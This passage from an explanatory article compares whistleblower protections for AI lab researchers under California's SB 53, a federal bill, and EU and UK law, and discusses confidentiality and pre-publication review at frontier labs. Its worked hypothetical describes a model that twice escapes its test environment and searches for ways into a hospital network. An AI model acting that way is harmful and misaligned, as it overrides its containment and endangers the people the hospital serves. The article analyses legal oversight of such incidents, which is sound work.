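An older section of California's Labor Code, 1102.5, protects employees in any role who report suspected violations of law to the government or to someone at the company with the power to act. It would therefore protect a pretraining researcher who reported a suspected breach of SB 53, but she would have weaker protection if the danger she saw was legal.

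In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, that would be broader than SB 53. In the EU, the 2019 Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | Federal bill, as introduced | EU directive and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and contractors | Workers, contractors, former staff and job applicants |
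| What | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Breaches of federal law, some security weaknesses, and failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Breaches of the AI Act |
| To whom | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers and some colleagues | Federal authorities, Congress and people inside the company | The employer, public authorities and sometimes the public |

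The federal bill would also stop employers from making staff waive these rights in a contract. The European directive gives the most protection for public disclosure. It covers someone who goes to the press if the authorities have failed to act on her report in time, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public. But the directive takes effect through national laws, and a researcher employed in San Francisco by an American company would struggle to use one to get her job back. Google DeepMind's London staff are also outside the EU, but Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 protects workers who report a danger to health or safety through the channels it recognises.

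### One disclosure under SB 53

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco monitors new models for a large developer. She finds that a model twice escaped its test environment and searched for ways into a hospital network. The company's published safety framework requires it to pause training after such an event, but her manager records both escapes as false alarms and training continues. She sends the logs to the attorney general, and a week later the company fires her for mishandling sensitive information.

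She counts as a covered employee because her job is to detect such incidents, and the attorney general is a permitted recipient. She might struggle to show that the escapes threatened more than 50 people, since the model never got into the hospital network. But SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published framework, so she can rely on the company's apparent breach of that framework instead. She needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, not proof.

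The company's confidentiality policy would not defeat her claim, because SB 53 bars developers from enforcing policies that prevent protected disclosures. In court, she would first have to show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have fired her anyway for a legitimate and independent reason. If she won, the court could also order the company to pay her lawyers' fees.

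If she also sent the logs to METR, SB 53 does not clearly protect that disclosure, because METR is not a government authority and its staff are not her colleagues. The company could argue that it fired her only for contacting METR, and it would win if it could prove that it would have fired her even without her report to the attorney general. She would have even less protection if she had gone only to METR or a newspaper.

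Even if OpenAI did fire Korbak for how he communicated with METR, SB 53 would probably not cover those communications on the facts he has published. They were part of an investigation that OpenAI had requested, and he has not described them as reports of a legal violation. External evaluators have become one of the main checks on frontier labs, but the law protects employees much better when they give evidence to a government office than when they give it to an evaluator. Lawmakers could close this gap by adding approved evaluators to the list of those who can receive protected disclosures, perhaps beginning with the auditors on California's new register.

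### Confidentiality and limits on publishing

A frontier lab has to keep some secrets. A criminal with stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could run the model without safeguards. Companies must also protect the privacy of their customers and staff, and a researcher who ignored these duties would herself be a danger. A company can therefore enforce confidentiality without suppressing dissent.

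Whether a rule protects confidentiality or suppresses criticism depends partly on what it forbids. Confidentiality rules protect particular information, whether or not it embarrasses the company. OpenAI's old exit contracts went much further. They let the company punish former employees for expressing a critical opinion about something already public, which no need for secrecy could justify.

It also matters whether a company treats good and bad news alike. If it lets researchers describe successful safety tests in more detail than failed ones, it is probably protecting its reputation, since the same secrets are at stake in both. Google's treatment of Gebru's paper looks suspicious for this reason, if her colleagues were right that others routinely missed the deadline.

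Confidentiality is easier to defend if staff can report a secret to someone with the power to act. American lawyers have some of the strictest confidentiality duties of any occupation, but the American Bar Association's model rules allow them to reveal a client's secrets to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury. The legal profession drafted that exception, and state courts adopt such rules, so no single client can remove it. Safety researchers depend mostly on exceptions written by their employers or by lawmakers.

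Review before publication is harder to judge than a firing because the public seldom learns what a company has held back. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review and imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Current and former researchers told the newspaper that DeepMind had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT for fear of seeming hostile to OpenAI, and that the company was reluctant to publish results that made its own model, Gemini, look worse than rivals. DeepMind replied that it routinely publishes work on security flaws after giving the people responsible time to fix them.

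An embargo on a new training method mostly protects a commercial advantage, but a six-month embargo on safety results may leave other developers repeating a mistake the company has already found, in new models they release every few weeks. A company can justify a short delay on safety grounds if it needs time to repair a flaw, but not if it wants to avoid embarrassment. A researcher waiting for approval may not know which reason applies.

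Apollo's agreement with OpenAI offers a partial solution. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may then explain how the missing evidence affects its conclusions. A company could give its own safety researchers the same terms, with a deadline for each review and the right to appeal to a director. Outsiders would still not see all the confidential information, but they would learn when a company had withheld evidence from a safety paper.
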